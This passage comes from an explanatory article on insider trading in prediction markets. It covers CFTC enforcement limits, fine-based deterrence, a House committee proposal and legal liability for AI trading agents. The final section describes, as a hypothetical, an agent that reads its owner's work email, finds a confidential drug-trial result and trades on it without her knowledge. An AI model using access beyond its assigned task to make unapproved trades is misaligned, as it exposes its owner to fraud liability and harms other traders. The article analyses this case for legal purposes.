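The gap could exist even if the authorities are following up on every referral. One person may own several of the wallets, some referrals will turn out to involve innocent trading, and investigations usually stay secret until someone faces charges. But the workload could grow quickly. If a quarter of Kalshi's 80 referrals deserved a full investigation, and each one took two lawyers six months, those 20 cases would occupy 20 lawyers for a year. The CFTC's enforcement staff also have to police futures on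 oil, grain and interest rates.

The agency therefore has good reason to leave small cases to the exchanges. Its February advisory publicised two cases that Kalshi had already punished, a move Katten calls unusual. Leaving cases to the exchanges saves public money, but deterrence then depends on how often they catch people and how much they fine them.

Suppose a trader who is caught must give up her profit and pay a fine of m times that profit. An illegal trade that is sure to win has a negative expected value only if

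chance of punishment > 1 ÷ (1 + m).

If a trader only has to return the profit, even a 90% chance of punishment leaves her better off on average. If she must also pay a fine of three times the profit, the trade loses money on average once the chance of punishment exceeds 25%. With a fine of ten times the profit, that threshold falls to about 9%. Prison deters much more, but only in cases that prosecutors have time to bring.

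Some of the work could fall to the SEC, which regulates "security-based swaps". Under US law, a contract on an event at a single company can be one of these swaps if the event directly affects the company's finances. A contract on quarterly profit fits that description better than one on the words a chief executive will use on a call. The delivery company's order count is somewhere in between.

Tips from colleagues could help catch insiders who never trigger an alert. The CFTC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects, but only when the penalties exceed $1 million. A tip about Van Dyke would have qualified only if a court had added about $590,000 in penalties to his alleged profit. Many insiders in thin markets make too little for a colleague to earn anything by reporting them. A whistleblower bill before the House, H.R. 11092, will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress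 ends in January 2027.

### The House committee's proposal

The House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry in May into how Kalshi and Polymarket verify identities, enforce location limits and detect insiders. Its chairman, James Comer, cited a New York Times investigation that found more than 80 Polymarket users with suspiciously timed bets (*Comer Launches Investigation Into Insider Trading on Prediction Market Platforms*).

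The committee published a memorandum on 13 November after collecting about 1,700 pages of documents and receiving five staff briefings from the companies. The Block's *House Oversight Chair calls for possible ban on government officials’ prediction market* (2026) reports that the memorandum recommends legislation to restrict or ban betting by federal employees, lawmakers and congressional staff. A narrower law might cover only contracts about the government. The committee also wants Congress to encourage exchanges and federal agencies to share the information they need to enforce the limits.

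Fathi (2026) points out in *Congress Weighs Prediction Market Trading Ban Amid Insider Trading Concerns* that the proposed restrictions could apply even without evidence that an official had inside information. This would make cases much easier to prove. An investigator would need to show only that the account belonged to an official and that the contract was on the banned list, without having to establish what the official knew at the time of the trade.

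An outright ban would also stop a park ranger from betting $20 on a football match, so the narrower version looks better. Neither version would cover the tipped friend, who does not work for the government. An exchange can block officials at sign-up only if it knows who they are, and agencies might resist handing over the names of people in secret units, who have the most valuable information.

### When no person chose the trade

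An AI agent makes responsibility harder to assign because legal liability usually depends on what a person knew or intended. The table separates existing US law, companies' contract terms, and questions that courts have yet to settle.

| Party | Law | Contract | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | She is normally bound by trades her software makes, and is liable for fraud if she acted intentionally or recklessly | Robinhood's terms make her responsible even for trades she did not confirm | Whether it is reckless to give a trading agent access to confidential files |
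| Developer | It is liable if it wilfully helps someone break the rules | OpenAI and Anthropic require human review of some financial decisions | Whether it must answer for a harmful strategy that its agent learned by itself |
| Broker | A firm registered with the CFTC must supervise how its staff and agents handle customers' accounts | Robinhood disclaims any duty to supervise outside agents | Whether the duty extends to software that the customer chose |
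| Exchange | It must monitor trading and have controls against disruption by electronic orders | Its rulebook lets it discipline customers | How far it must go to distinguish agents from people |

The first point in the table is the most settled. Under a 2000 federal law, a contract is not invalid merely because software made it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Someone who funds and switches on an agent will therefore find it hard to get out of a losing trade by saying she never saw the order.

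Liability for fraud is less certain. If a drug company employee gives her agent a confidential trial result and tells it to bet, she has used the information just as surely as if she had placed the order herself.

Now suppose she connected the agent to her work email to manage her calendar. The agent finds the trial result there and buys contracts on the company while she is asleep. She did not intend the trade and may never have read the email. A prosecutor would have to argue that she was reckless, and would have a stronger case if the app had warned her that the agent could trade on anything it read. If she later sees the reason for the trade in the agent's log and lets it buy more, she can no longer claim that she didn't know.

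If the agent instead found the result on a public website where someone else had leaked it, she would be in much the same position as the stranger on the train. The trade would probably be legal, though it could still break an exchange's rules.

An owner who approves every order and reads the sources leaves a record of what she knew, while one who never looks can say she knew nothing. If courts accept that excuse, careful oversight will increase an owner's legal risk, which gives owners a reason to avoid it. Courts could prevent this by treating a failure to set basic limits, or to read clear warnings, as reckless. Regulators could also publish minimum precautions for owners, which would give courts a standard for judging recklessness.

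Exchange discipline avoids much of this difficulty. Kalshi punished Klein although he called his bet a mistake, and DeNault said that any trade that breaks the rules, however small, will lead to punishment. Taken literally, his statement would cover a candidate whose agent bought $50 of contracts on her race without telling her. A fair exchange would consider her ignorance when setting the fine, but it could cancel her winnings and require her to block the market whether or not she knew about the trade.

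Singapore's highest court dealt with a similar problem in a 2020 decision about a fixed-rule bot. After a technical failure, a market maker's program had sold cryptocurrency on the exchange Quoine at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day. The court had to decide whether the market maker had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, though no person had been involved when the trades took place. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program.

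That approach works when a program always does the same thing in the same conditions. It is less useful for an agent that reads the news and invents a strategy its owner never considered. A court could look at the owner's instructions, but it would learn little from "make money on politics" about what she expected. The developer knew even less, because it could not tell which markets she would enter.

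Quoine lost the case because its terms described completed trades as irreversible and gave it no right to undo these. If a prediction market expects agents to make absurd trades, its rules should already let it cancel them, set a deadline for doing so, and define an obvious price error. Otherwise it will have to choose between enforcing an absurd trade and breaking its contract with the customer who profited.

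A customer who loses money might also try to blame the company that sold her the agent. A company that advertises an agent specifically for trading event contracts may be more exposed than one that sells a general chatbot. US law requires many businesses that give commodity trading advice to register with the CFTC. An exemption for standardised advice does not cover advisers that direct clients' accounts. It is an open question whether a company directs an account when its software places orders on the customer's instructions and through her own login. If so, sellers of such agents would need to register or find another exemption.

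Brokers can more easily avoid responsibility, because the duty to supervise their own staff and agents does not obviously cover ChatGPT when a customer connects it herself. But Robinhood's disclaimer applies only between Robinhood and its customers, so it can't bind the CFTC or remove a duty that the law imposes. The disclaimer is also less convincing for Robinhood's in-app agents, because the company provides them.

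People who traded against a faulty or dishonest agent have little chance of recovering money from the exchange. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a customer who sues a licensed exchange for failing to enforce its rules must show that the exchange acted in bad faith. An exchange that carelessly missed an alert would usually not be liable under that standard, so pressure to improve surveillance has to come mainly from the CFTC.
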